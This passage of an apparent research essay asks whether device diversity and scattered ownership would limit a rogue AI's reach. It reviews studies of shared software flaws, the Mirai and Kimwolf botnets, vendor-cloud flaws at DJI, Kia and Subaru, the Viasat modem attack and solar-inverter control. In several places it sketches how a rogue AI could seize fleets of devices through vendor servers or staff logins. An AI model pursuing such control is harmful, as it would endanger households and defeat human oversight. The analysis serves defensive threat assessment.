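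This is some of the first direct evidence on Demski's worry that AIs trained in similar ways would write software with the same weaknesses. The evidence is limited because it comes from one small program, and a mistake in geometry is not a security flaw. Stronger models released since then should make fewer mistakes, but they could still share the ones that remain. Vogel, Berger and Kapitza (2026), in *PatchyBFT*, are more hopeful about using AI to create diversity. They had language models rewrite up to 65% of the code in systems that keep several copies of the same data in agreement. Four copies can typically tolerate one that misbehaves, but if all four run the same code, one bug can compromise all of them. The rewritten versions passed their tests, and in a small trial the models removed three security bugs that nobody had told them about. Vogel and colleagues still consider it an open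 question whether code from different models fails independently.

Testing may never fully settle whether diversity will stop malware from spreading. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Anyone relying on device diversity has a similar problem, because nobody can count the undiscovered flaws that devices share.

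### What operating systems share

People can count the flaws that have already come to light, though. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, took 2,270 flaws that a US government database had recorded in eleven operating systems between 1994 and 2011, and checked which systems each flaw affected. A few of the 55 pairs show the pattern:

| Pair of operating systems | Flaws in each | Flaws in both |
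|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 |
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 495 and 560 | 265 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 and 444 | 66 |
| OpenBSD and NetBSD (both BSD) | 153 and 143 | 45 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 426 and 444 | 17 |
| Red Hat and Windows 2003 | 444 and 560 | 2 |
| Debian and Windows 2008 | 213 and 334 | 0 |

Whether two operating systems share flaws depends on whether they have a common ancestry. Windows 2008 shared 84% of its flaws with Windows 2003, so for this purpose they were nearly the same system. Windows and Linux shared almost no flaws. These results favor diversity more than the programming experiments did. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), a survey, describes similar evidence from a study of 6,000 flaws published in 2007, which found that alternative components for web servers were generally not open to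 the same attack.

The exceptions were in code that nearly everyone uses. Garcia and colleagues counted the flaws that an attacker could use over the network against servers stripped of most of their software. Only one affected as many as six of the eleven systems. It was in their handling of TCP, part of the same set of internet rules that Treck's library implements, and it could knock a machine offline but not let an intruder take it over. Another flaw affected five systems because they used the same program for looking up internet addresses. Aucsmith had offered shared biochemistry as a reason to be comfortable with standard parts, but these results suggest that a flaw reaches furthest when it is in a shared part. *Risks of Monoculture* points out that if the flaw is in the rules themselves, writing new software that follows the same rules won't remove it.

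The counts could be wrong in either direction. Garcia and colleagues assumed that one attack would work on every system with a given flaw, although an attacker might need a different version for each. But the database sometimes missed affected systems. Red Hat wasn't listed for the six-system flaw, even though some releases were listed as affected on its own website. The data also covers servers and desktop computers from fifteen or more years ago, and the makers of cheap devices may reuse each other's code more freely.

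### Different but worse

Diversity can also fail when the versions have separate flaws, because the added versions may be less secure. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, simulated attacks on an office network of 2,003 computers and found that diversity could improve security, reduce it or make no difference, depending on the quality of the versions. In one comparison, ten versions that each had a 20% chance of being vulnerable led to 1.5 times as much damage as a single version with a 10% chance.

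If quality is equal, diversity mostly changes how the damage is distributed. Suppose each version of a program has a one-in-five chance of containing a flaw an attacker can use. With one version everywhere, the attacker gets every machine one time in five and otherwise gets none. With ten equally common versions, the attacker gets some machines about nine times in ten but almost never more than half. The average is a fifth of the machines in both cases. A firm that cares about its average losses therefore has little reason to pay for diversity, while a society that could survive losing a fifth of its machines but not all of them has a very good reason to. In the simulation, damage also rose in sudden jumps under monoculture and gradually under diversity.

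Chen and colleagues also found that diversifying applications, libraries and operating systems together reduced the damage by 39%. But in that test they made the diversified software half as likely to be vulnerable, so the better code may account for most of the improvement.

Diversity means more work for an attacker who has to find a way into each version, though perhaps not as much as one would hope. In *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, a post to a security mailing list, Cowan (2003) wrote that an intelligent adversary can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort of defeating one. The defender's effort also about doubles. This fits the containment argument's premise that work grows with the number of kinds, but the growth is only proportional, so halving the effort per kind cancels out doubling the number of kinds. Shared flaws reduce the work further,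 and Chen and colleagues found that assuming independence overestimates the attacker's effort.

A defender can also keep changing the mixture. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity* (Chen, Cam and Xu, 2021) simulated networks that switched between software versions, either on a schedule or after detecting an attack. Switching in response to attacks worked much better in most cases, while scheduled changes helped only if they were frequent and widespread, which was expensive. The US Navy has developed a related system, RHIMES, that introduces diversity into the industrial controllers on its ships. The Navy can do this because it runs its own machines. Few households could replace a thermostat's firmware during an attack, and if the vendor did it for them, every thermostat would have to accept new software from the vendor's server.

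## How far have botnets spread across different devices?

The monoculture dispute was mostly about desktop computers, but in 2016 a program called Mirai hijacked household cameras, video recorders and routers from many different makers. Its operators used them for denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send a website or network so much traffic that ordinary users can't get through. The victims included Krebs on Security, a blog by the journalist Brian Krebs, and Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. The attack on Dyn disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter.

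*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs what happened from several kinds of record, mainly a network telescope, which is a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that logs incoming traffic. Infected devices tried addresses more or less at random to find new victims, so some of their attempts reached the telescope, and a quirk in Mirai's code made them recognisable. Over seven months the telescope logged 116 billion attempts from 55 million addresses. There were far fewer infected devices than addresses, because internet providers keep giving devices new ones, so the researchers counted how many devices were searching at the start of each hour.

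By this measure, Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours, and the number of infected devices then stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 in September 2016. It peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November, when a new variant began exploiting a flaw in some routers, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

The researchers then used internet scans to identify the infected devices. Only 31.5% of the replies revealed a device's type, model or maker. Among those, the most common makers were Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, ZyXEL and MikroTik. Dahua, which makes cameras and recorders, accounted for 36% of the replies over encrypted web connections, and D-Link accounted for 38% of those from a file-transfer service.

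Mirai got into its first few hundred thousand devices using factory-set passwords that owners had never changed. The code its creators published in September 2016 contained 62 username and password combinations. Across all the later variants, the researchers found 371 different passwords and linked them to 84 devices or makers.

So a shared password habit, which the 2018 home survey also found, was enough to feed a real outbreak. In the epidemic model, this habit raises the share of vulnerable devices no matter who wrote the firmware. Different processors did not protect the devices either. *A Principled Approach to Measuring the IoT Ecosystem* (Kumar, 2020) reports Mirai variants for seven processor types.

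The devices did have some software in common, though, since many household devices run a stripped-down version of Linux. Some of the passwords also belonged to products from HiSilicon and Realtek, which mainly sell chips to other manufacturers, so the passwords may sometimes have come with a shared component.

Mirai infections were also concentrated in a fairly narrow range of places and products. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infections in September 2016, and ten networks had 44%. The mix of device makers changed little apart from the early growth and the router flaw in November. One group of operators kept adding passwords, yet its botnet ranked only 19th by a rough measure of size among the 33 that the researchers could tell apart. The botnet that ranked first showed no such development. This is modest evidence for the containment argument, since reaching new kinds of device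 took extra work that did not always produce a larger botnet. But rivals were after the same devices, which could also explain the low ranking.

### Two million cheap boxes

Because Mirai's code was public, other people could build on it. One descendant, Aisuru, appeared in late 2024. Its Android variant, Kimwolf, followed in October 2025 and grew much larger. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in January that Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices, based on an estimate from the security firm Synthient. The Chinese firm XLab estimated at least 1.8 million. XLab had seen 2.7 million IP addresses, but warned against counting each one as a device.

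About two thirds of the infected devices were Android TV boxes, which sell for $40 to $400 under many obscure brands. Digital photo frames were also commonly infected. Krebs reported that, despite the variety of brands, the boxes and frames relied on a handful of circuit boards with no discernible security. As with Treck's library, products from different makers shared a weakness, in this case the absence of security.

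Many of the boxes were behind home routers, which normally block connections from outside. But in many homes, an app or device was already relaying strangers' traffic for a residential proxy service, a company that rents out ordinary people's internet connections. Some of these services didn't stop their customers from reaching other devices in the home. Synthient warned 11 providers in December 2025, and the largest, IPIDEA, appears to have fixed the problem.

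Kimwolf's operators made money by selling access to these connections, installing apps and selling denial-of-service attacks. The traffic they relayed included advertising fraud, attempts to take over accounts and mass copying of websites.

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted together against the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The four contained more than three million devices in total, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, nearly 50 times the traffic that Mirai sent to Krebs's blog. Krebs on Security reported that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in May on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf.

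### What came after Kimwolf

The operation did not reduce the problem for long. In June 2026, *One year later*, a report by Nokia, a network company that had helped with the operation, said that Kimwolf was no longer active but had broken up into more than 20 competing botnets. Over the year, the number of devices available for attacks on a given day had risen from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million. But the individual botnets were smaller, and a typical attack used 20,000 to 30,000 devices, down from hundreds of thousands.

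Even Kimwolf may have survived in some form. In August, *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) reported that a seventh version had been running since February, a month before the authorities seized the servers. Accounts of the attacks differ. Nokia counted up to 10,000 a day in June, at least as many as before the seizure, while *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026) described attacks in September as fewer but more intense.

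New botnets have continued to appear. In August, Poireault (2026), in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*, described another descendant of Mirai that relays traffic. The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (2026) reported in November on a botnet with more than 100,000 active devices a day. ThreatRoundup's *GreedyRat Turns Cheap Android TV Boxes Into a Bandwidth Black Market* (2026) gives a figure of 450,000 for just one of the operators' accounts, so the two estimates probably count different things. (Some TV boxes even leave the factory infected, including 1.3 million in a botnet that Google and its partners dismantled in November, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).)

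FlyLegit, another recent botnet, has versions for seven types of processor and relies on weak passwords and old flaws, according to IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026). Yet researchers counted only about 2,000 active devices in mainland China over six days in September. The count leaves out the rest of the world, but it suggests that running on many kinds of hardware is not enough to make a botnet large.

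### A tiny share of all devices

Even the largest of these botnets included only a tiny fraction of the world's connected devices. Computerworld gives a total of 8.4 billion for 2017, and IoT Analytics counted 21.1 billion at the end of 2025.

| Botnet | Estimated size | Share of connected devices |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai at its peak, November 2016 | 600,000 | 0.007%, or 1 in 14,000 |
| Kimwolf, around January 2026 | 2 million | 0.009%, or 1 in 10,500 |
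| All devices available for attacks on one day, mid-2026 | 8–9 million | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 |

These shares are rough, since the totals and the botnet counts may not cover the same kinds of device, and nobody can count botnets that have escaped notice. Still, a few million hijacked cameras and TV boxes are a small fraction of the Internet of Things, and no known botnet has come close to holding most of the world's devices. The shares would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change that conclusion.

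These figures are much weaker evidence that device diversity kept botnets small. The 21.1 billion devices include shelf labels and meters that botnet operators may never have tried to hijack. In a conference talk, Nokia (2026) estimated that 100 to 200 million home devices were open to this kind of attack. Kimwolf's two million would be 1% to 2% of those, over a hundred times the share in the table.

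The operators also had little reason to infect every device they could, because they wanted money and some devices are worth far more than others. Nokia reports that customers paid up to $95 to rent one American home address for two weeks, compared with 30 cents for one in Eastern Europe. It attributes the demand largely to AI companies that want home connections to collect training data. A bigger botnet can also attract the police. Mirai's published code avoided about 340 million internet addresses, including some belonging to the US Department of Defense, so its creators deliberately gave up some reach. A rogue AI that wanted as many devices as possible might not make the same choice.

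Competition also keeps each botnet small. Mirai shut out rival malware on the devices it infected, and FlyLegit also removes its competitors. *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* tracked this contest using 7,500 decoy devices, which received 300 million infection attempts. Particular strains were closely tied to particular networks, and their creators copied one another's tactics. After the authorities took down one large botnet in August 2025, other operators were using its devices in new attacks within days, according to Nokia's *DDoS in 2025*. The size of the largest botnet therefore understates how many devices a single operator without rivals could hold. A botnet can also regrow quickly, as Kimwolf did after one earlier takedown, when it went from almost nothing back to two million devices in a couple of days.

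### Why so few physical effects?

The published accounts of Mirai, Aisuru and Kimwolf describe harm to websites, networks and bank balances, but almost no physical effects. The nearest case is a November 2016 attack on the routers of Deutsche Telekom's customers. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, more than 900,000 customers lost their connection. The outage was serious, but the attackers weren't operating any machinery.

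One explanation is that botnet operators lack a motive to interfere with a device's normal functions. Operators who rent out a hijacked TV box's internet connection make the most money if the box keeps playing films, because an owner who notices something odd may unplug it. There is also no obvious way to make money from moving a stranger's camera.

Another reason is that routers, recorders and photo frames can do very little in the physical world, even when someone has complete control of them. The same botnets could have had more physical effect if they had been full of boilers and door locks.

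Difficulty may also have played a part, although these cases don't test it. Antonakakis and colleagues attribute Mirai's success partly to its simplicity, which let it run on many different devices. Every device on the internet can send traffic, so the operators needed only one sort of instruction for cameras, printers and routers alike. Opening a valve or steering a robot takes instructions that suit the particular machine. The botnets therefore show access on a large scale, and command over one function that all the devices shared. They tell us little about whether the same people could have commanded the functions that differ. (Switching many hijacked appliances on or off at once, which could affect a power grid, would be an intermediate case.)

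I think the operators' motives and choice of devices mostly explain the lack of physical effects, since there is no sign that they tried to cause any and failed.

 Diversity may have made such attempts harder, but nobody learns much about a lock from burglars who never tried the door.

### Why the devices stay vulnerable

Scattered ownership did not stop these botnets from growing, and it makes the devices much harder to repair. Antonakakis and colleagues point out that the owner of a household device can rarely be identified from public information, and that its maker usually cannot contact them. Even an owner who hears about the problem may not be able to tell which device is infected. Restarting a device removed the original Mirai, but the device could be reinfected if its password stayed the same.

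Owners often can't fix their devices, as with PHP on old routers. Censys explains that consumer firmware usually comes as one sealed package, so only the maker can replace a faulty part. In July 2026, Censys found more than 500,000 machines on the internet that still reported running Boa, a small web server whose development stopped in 2005. Boa often reaches products through the development kits that come with chips, and the companies that sell those products may not know it is there. Synthient's *A broken system fueling botnets* advises owners of infected TV boxes to wipe or destroy them.

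Police can seize the servers that command a botnet, but the vulnerable devices remain. Censys found that only 9% of Aisuru's known command servers were still active after the March operation, but within four months the number of known servers was more than double what it had been before the operation. These figures come from a public database that relies on volunteers' reports, so they are a better guide to the trend than to the exact number of servers. Operators also plan for seizures. Nokia describes five linked botnets whose operators set them up so that losing one would not affect the others.

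Internet providers have had more success, because each one can act for many scattered owners. Between September 2016 and February 2017, three providers in Colombia, Vietnam and Latin America more widely accounted for about 30% of the gross fall in Mirai infections. Antonakakis and colleagues think that some providers had probably stepped in. In May 2026, a Latin American provider began blocking botnet commands on its network, and Nokia saw an immediate drop in attack traffic, although the devices were still infected. Clearing up the last infections takes a long time. The Register's *Mirai, Mirai, pwn them all, who's the greatest botnet on the whole?* (2017) reported about 34,000 addresses with signs of Mirai a year after it first appeared.

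### Rules against shared weaknesses

Governments have begun to regulate the practices that made these botnets possible. In the UK, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has banned universal default passwords on most consumer connected devices since 29 April 2024. Each device must have its own password or let the user set one. Makers must also provide a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long they will supply updates, although the law sets no minimum period.

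This ban targets the weakness that Mirai exploits. It applies to every maker that sells in the UK, so it can reduce the share of vulnerable devices across hundreds of brands without changing how diverse their software is. It would do less against Kimwolf, because a rule about passwords does little for a box that doesn't require one. It also doesn't change older devices already in people's homes.

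The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is broader, covering most hardware and software products with a digital connection. It will require these products to be secure by default, and makers will have to fix flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. The Act entered into force in December 2024, and makers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026. As of December 2026, its main requirements are due to apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them.

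Neither law directly covers most of the devices in these botnets. More than 40% of Mirai's infections were in three countries outside Europe, and the US rules that Censys describes cover government purchases or are voluntary. European rules could still help elsewhere if makers prefer to sell one secure version worldwide. That seems more likely for a large camera company than for a TV box maker whose brand may disappear before inspectors find the product.

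The EU Act also favours automatic security updates, which don't depend on reaching a device's owner. In 2016, for example, Deutsche Telekom used its own update system to repair its customers' routers fairly quickly. Such a system also lets one company change the software on every router it supplies.

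## Can one company's servers command a whole fleet?

Deutsche Telekom could repair its customers' routers quickly because the routers already took instructions from its servers. Many household devices work in a similar way. When somebody taps "start cleaning" in an app, the phone often sends the request to the vendor's cloud servers, even if the vacuum cleaner is in the same room. The servers check which account the request came from, look up that account's devices, and pass the command on. The vacuum cleaner receives the command over a connection that it opened to the servers when its owner switched it on and has kept open ever since.

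A connected device opens a connection from inside the home to its vendor's servers, which lets the owner turn the heating on from another country, for example. The home router blocks outside connections but allows this one because the device opened it from inside. Somebody who controls the vendor's servers therefore doesn't have to find each device, guess its password or get past its router.

Those servers may be far from the homes. *Connecting the Dots* (Jakaria, Huang and Das) cites earlier research that found connected devices exchanged 35% of their traffic with servers on another continent.

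The owners' safety then depends heavily on one check that matches accounts to devices. If the servers get it wrong, a single customer may be able to reach everyone else's devices.

### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners

That happened to DJI, a Chinese company best known for drones, in February 2026. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, had bought a Romo, DJI's first robot vacuum cleaner, which costs about $2,000 and has cameras and a microphone. He wanted to drive it with a PlayStation controller, so he wrote his own remote-control app with the help of an AI coding assistant.

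The app had to prove to DJI's servers that Azdoufal owned his Romo. The servers accepted the proof, but also gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 other robots in 24 countries, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. He could watch live video from strangers' homes, listen through the microphones, see maps of the rooms and tell roughly where each robot was from its internet address. A post that Popular Science reproduces puts the number of robots above 10,000 and says an outsider could also have moved them.

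Azdoufal insists that he didn't hack anything. Android Authority's *How one guy accidentally hacked all a company's robot vacuums* (2026) explains that DJI checked that a user was a genuine customer but did not tie that check to particular devices, so any customer could get into other customers' devices. Azdoufal took his findings to the technology site The Verge, which contacted DJI.

DJI's account is more flattering to the company than the press's. In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI says it found the problem itself during a routine review in late January, and that two independent researchers later reported the same flaw. It told Popular Science that it had released fixes on 8 and 10 February. Both took effect without any action from owners. DJI attributes the unusual activity mainly to researchers' tests and says it found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data.

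According to the online retailer Galaxus, The Verge criticised DJI for initially saying it had blocked the access when its early measures evidently had not solved the problem. Galaxus dates the definite end of the access to 11 February. Other weaknesses remained. Android Authority reported on 17 February that people could still bypass the PIN protecting a vacuum's camera, and TechSpot reported that The Verge considered another flaw too severe to describe. In March, DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reported that DJI had promised a $30,000 reward to the engineer who uncovered the vulnerability.

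The Romo had passed several security assessments before this happened. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* lists a 2025 certificate for a European standard that bans default passwords and requires secure updates, and the top rating in another scheme that included attempts to break in. These assessments may well have been right about the robot, but the mistake was on DJI's servers, and even a well-protected device will carry out a stranger's command if the server passes it on.

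Scattered ownership offered almost no protection here, since 7,000 households in 24 countries all depended on the same check. The case is a weaker test of device diversity because most of the devices were the same product. But the same servers also exposed some of DJI's power stations, which are large portable batteries and have little in common mechanically with vacuum cleaners.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, asks Fortune readers to imagine an AI agent controlling a whole community's Nest or Ring devices in the same way. The comparison is fair about access, although Google and Amazon run those brands on separate systems, and DJI's flaw opened neither. Robot vacuums also have very little physical power. Someone who controlled all 7,000 could have spied on many people but could not have done much damage to their homes.

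### Unlocking a car without steering it

Cars are heavier, and their makers run vendor clouds too. In June 2024 a group of researchers found that a flaw in the website Kia customers use to manage their cars exposed millions of vehicles. In November 2024 Sam Curry, a member of that group, and Shubham Shah found a flaw in Subaru's Starlink service that gave them access to the company's connected cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. They made the flaw public in January 2025.

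| Function | Kia | Subaru |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the car | Exposed on most newer models | Exposed, with a year of past locations |
| Locking and unlocking | Exposed on most newer models | Exposed |
| Starting and stopping the engine remotely | Exposed on most newer models | Exposed |
| Horn and lights | Exposed on most newer models | Not reported |
| Cameras | Exposed on some models | Not reported |
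| Brakes and steering | Not exposed | Not reported |

The Kia flaw did not give access to the engine immobiliser either, according to The Drive's *Hackers Found Millions of Kias Could Be Tracked*. An intruder could therefore have unlocked a parked car and started its engine, but not driven it away remotely. The "stop" function reverses a remote start, and neither set of findings describes anyone halting a car in traffic. Both flaws also exposed a lot of personal information, including owners' addresses.

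Curry's *Hacking Kia* lists what each model exposed, and the exposure grew as Kia added features. Most of the 2018 models exposed nothing or only their location. Every model listed from 2022 to 2025 exposed its location, locks, horn and lights, and all but one could also be started remotely. A car with the right hardware was exposed even if nobody used these features or had paid for the subscription.

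The Subaru flaw was in a system for the company's own employees. In *Hacking Subaru*, Curry describes how the researchers unlocked a friend's car with her permission. She got no message telling her that they had added themselves to her account. Fixing the flaw kept outsiders out, but Subaru's staff still needed broad access to do their jobs. As Curry points out, an 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a car in California without setting off any alarm, and "the whole thing relies on trust". A rogue AI might not need a flaw if it obtained an employee's login or if the company had put it to work in customer support.

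Differences between car companies provided some protection. Kia's flaw didn't work on Subarus, so the researchers had to find a separate way into each company. This was a limited obstacle, because the same group had reported problems at many other carmakers in January 2023, including BMW, Ferrari, Honda and Mercedes-Benz. Neiko Rivera, one of the researchers and a former employee of the carmaker Rivian, told reporters that people in the industry tend to have experience with either the computers inside cars or web security, but not both. Differences between models within a company provided much less protection, since one website could unlock cars as different as the Kia Soul and the Kia Telluride.

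### Satellite modems and wind turbines

The people who found these flaws all reported them. But on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an attacker used central control to do damage.

The target was KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. An intruder got into the part of the network that staff used to manage customers' modems, and sent destructive commands to a large number of modems at once. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) calls these "legitimate, targeted management commands". The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect. Tens of thousands of modems across Europe, including most of the active ones in Ukraine, dropped off the network, many of them within about 45 minutes. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists press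 reports in which US officials blamed Russia's military.

Viasat found no sign that anyone had tampered with the modems' firmware or used the normal update process. The attacker needed neither, because the modems already accepted commands from the network's managers. The attack did not have to spread from modem to modem, and it made no difference that thousands of separate customers owned them.

A division inside the network limited the damage. All the affected modems were in one consumer section, which another company, Skylogic, operated for Viasat. The attack did not affect the aircraft, ships and government customers that Viasat managed directly on the same satellite, or its networks elsewhere. So one company can have several separate control systems, and an intruder who captures one does not necessarily get the rest.

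The attack also, perhaps unintentionally, cut Enercon off from about 5,800 wind turbines it had made in Germany and elsewhere in central Europe, which relied on KA-SAT for remote monitoring and control. The turbines kept producing electricity because each one's own controller could run it automatically. Technicians had to visit sites to restore the connections.

The Enercon turbines kept working because their local controllers could run them without a distant server. Variety and dispersal did not help, since the turbines were much alike and many shared a single satellite link. But the attack cut the turbines off without sending them any commands. If the intruder had been able to send commands through Enercon's own system, being able to run offline would have helped only if someone had disconnected the turbines or their controllers had rejected the commands.

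### When nobody is attacking

Accidents also show how much a device depends on distant servers. On 19 and 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, had a major failure in its Northern Virginia region. It lasted about 14 and a half hours, with three distinct periods of trouble, based on the times in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Amazon traced the problem to the system that turns web addresses into numerical ones. Users reported that Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers had stopped working, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025).

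Eight Sleep makes beds that heat, cool and tilt, and it relied on AWS to control them. During the AWS outage, some customers were stuck sitting up or could not turn off the heat, according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds*. One woman had to unplug her bed. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243*, the beds reportedly stayed at their previous settings, and the company was developing an "outage mode" for use without the internet.

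Many of these companies were connected only by renting servers from Amazon. Counting vendor clouds can therefore overstate the number of independent systems, just as counting brands does for software. Jakaria and colleagues provide some evidence of how common this is. Between 2019 and 2022, they traced the connections of 25,123 devices in 5,413 homes whose owners had installed a monitoring tool. They sorted the domains the devices contacted into three groups: the maker's own, those of companies providing it with cloud or content delivery services, and everyone else's. The devices contacted more domains in the last two groups than in the first.

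A device may contact outside companies that cannot command it. A television, for example, may contact an advertising firm that has no way of changing the channel. A cloud provider has more power because it can interrupt everything that runs on its machines, as the AWS outage showed, but the outage did not show that a provider can use a customer's systems to send valid commands.

Robotaxis also depend on distant servers and staff. In June 2022, Cruise, which was then testing driverless cars in San Francisco, lost contact with its whole fleet, and nearly 60 cars stopped working over about 90 minutes, according to internal messages reported by Wired. Stopping is sensible for one car that has lost its connection, but dozens of cars stopping together block streets.

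On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, and many cars belonging to Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, stopped at or near junctions. Waymo said its cars could handle dead traffic lights by themselves and had crossed more than 7,000 that day. But they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe, and the flood of requests caused delays. Waymo suspended the service and said it would update the software on its whole fleet. The cars had a good deal of local control, but they all used the same procedure for requesting help and relied on the same group of staff.

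Neither case involved an intruder or remote steering. As evidence about a rogue AI, they support what the law of requisite variety suggests, which is that making a fleet stop is much easier than making it do something useful.

### Solar inverters

Among centrally controlled devices, solar inverters probably worry European governments most. Solar panels produce direct current, and an inverter turns it into the alternating current that homes and the grid use. Most modern inverters connect to the maker's servers so that owners can see their output and the maker can diagnose faults and send updates. Depending on the model, the maker may also be able to change settings or switch the inverter off.

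Millions of households and businesses own Europe's inverters, but few companies make them. In 2025 the European Solar Manufacturing Council, a trade association, cited estimates by the consultancy DNV that two Chinese makers, Huawei and Sungrow, had remote access to 168 gigawatts of solar capacity in Europe. The EU had about 338 gigawatts at the end of 2024. The two figures do not cover exactly the same area, but the two companies' systems might be able to reach roughly half of the total.

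That figure probably overstates what either company could command, because it is based on sales and some owners never connect their inverters to the internet. Large solar farms also often have their own control systems, which may restrict what the maker can do. The council represents European manufacturers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Even if the true figure were half as large, the market would still be highly concentrated.

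The best-known case of inverters being disabled came from a business dispute. In November 2024, owners in the United States and some other countries found that inverters made by the Chinese company Deye had stopped working and displayed a message saying they were not approved for use there. Sol-Ark had the exclusive right to sell Deye's inverters in the US. Deye said that an automatic authorisation check had disabled the inverters and that nobody had switched them off manually. Reuters could not establish how many were affected. Whether the shutdown was manual or automatic, software under the maker's control could stop equipment that other people owned. The case gives little indication of how much harm a deliberate attack could do.

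In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. The claim is hard to assess because the sources were anonymous and did not name the makers. An undocumented radio could let someone bypass the owner's firewall, but the report did not describe anyone using one to disable a grid.

Lithuania has responded most directly. A law that took effect for new installations in May 2025 bars companies from China and other countries Lithuania considers threats from remotely controlling solar, wind and storage sites above 100 kilowatts. Existing sites had another year to comply. Sites can keep these companies' equipment, and the law does not cover ordinary rooftop systems, which are far smaller than 100 kilowatts.

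The EU as a whole has moved more slowly. Its Net-Zero Industry Act requires governments to consider cybersecurity, among other criteria, in at least 30% of the renewable capacity they auction each year. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict suppliers it considers high-risk in critical sectors, including electricity. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and national governments. The Cyber Resilience Act will also cover connected inverters, whoever makes them.

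Much of this effort is about which countries' companies Europe can trust. That is reasonable if the danger is a hostile government, but choosing trusted suppliers helps less against a rogue AI. If European makers replaced Huawei and Sungrow and ran equally large vendor clouds, an intruder in one of those clouds could reach just as many inverters. In a 2025 report for another trade body, SolarPower Europe, DNV also recommended security standards for small solar installations, which would help regardless of the maker's nationality. Limits built into each inverter that no remote command could override would help too.

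### The case for central repair

One advantage of central control is that a single company can fix every device. Owners of DJI devices did not have to install anything. Subaru closed its flaw about 16 hours after Curry reported it. Kia took longer, from June until mid-August 2024, according to SoS-VO's *Millions of Kia Cars Were Vulnerable to Remote Hacking*. By contrast, many old routers and TV boxes will never get a fix.

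Vendors can also look for intruders, because every command passes through their servers. *Hackers Were Able to Remotely Hijack and Track Certain Subaru Models* (Smith, 2025) reports that Subaru said nobody had compromised customers' accounts, and Curry writes that Kia confirmed nobody had exploited its flaw maliciously. No one could give that assurance about a million cameras with no central records. These assurances come from the companies themselves, though, and the records are only useful if the companies can use them to tell an intruder's commands from a customer's. The quick repairs also began with researchers who wanted the flaws fixed, and an intruder who kept the flaws secret would have had longer to exploit them.

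If an attacker uses a company's remote repair channel to cut devices off from that channel, the company has to repair or replace them by hand. After the attack on Viasat, the company restored some modems over the air, but others could no longer connect to receive a fix. By the end of March 2022, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to its distributors. A factory reset could restore the disabled modems, but sending new ones was quicker.

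A vendor cloud also usually offers a fixed and sometimes short list of functions. Kia's website could sound a horn but had no command for the brakes, so even full control of the website would not have let someone drive the cars remotely. Makers can shorten the list further. DJI has announced a mode in which the Romo would process its video and maps without uploading them, although the company still listed it as "coming soon". Outside testers who examined the newer Romo P2 and its app in 2026 reported no security problems above low risk.

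A short list of functions is less reassuring if the same company can also change the device's software. Kia's customers could not use the website to install new firmware. A system that delivers updates is much more powerful, because a malicious or faulty update can give every device that accepts it functions that were never on the list. An intruder in the app's servers can do far less if the maker keeps its update system separate from them and has the device verify each update independently.

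## Can one supplier's compromise reach many kinds of device?

A device usually verifies an update by checking a digital signature, a method called code signing. The maker computes the signature from the update file and a secret key, and the device checks it with a matching public key. If anybody changes the file after the maker signs it, the check fails. This is a strong defence against a stranger who sends out malware disguised as an update, but it doesn't protect against tampering by the maker or by anyone who changes the file before the maker signs it.

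A supply-chain compromise can get past the check for either reason. It can start in three places, and different kinds of diversity fail in each case. A manufacturer can put malware into a device at the factory. Somebody can tamper with a shared component, such as a library, which carries malware into every product that contains it. Or an intruder can use a company's update channel to reach machines people already own.

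### Infected at the factory

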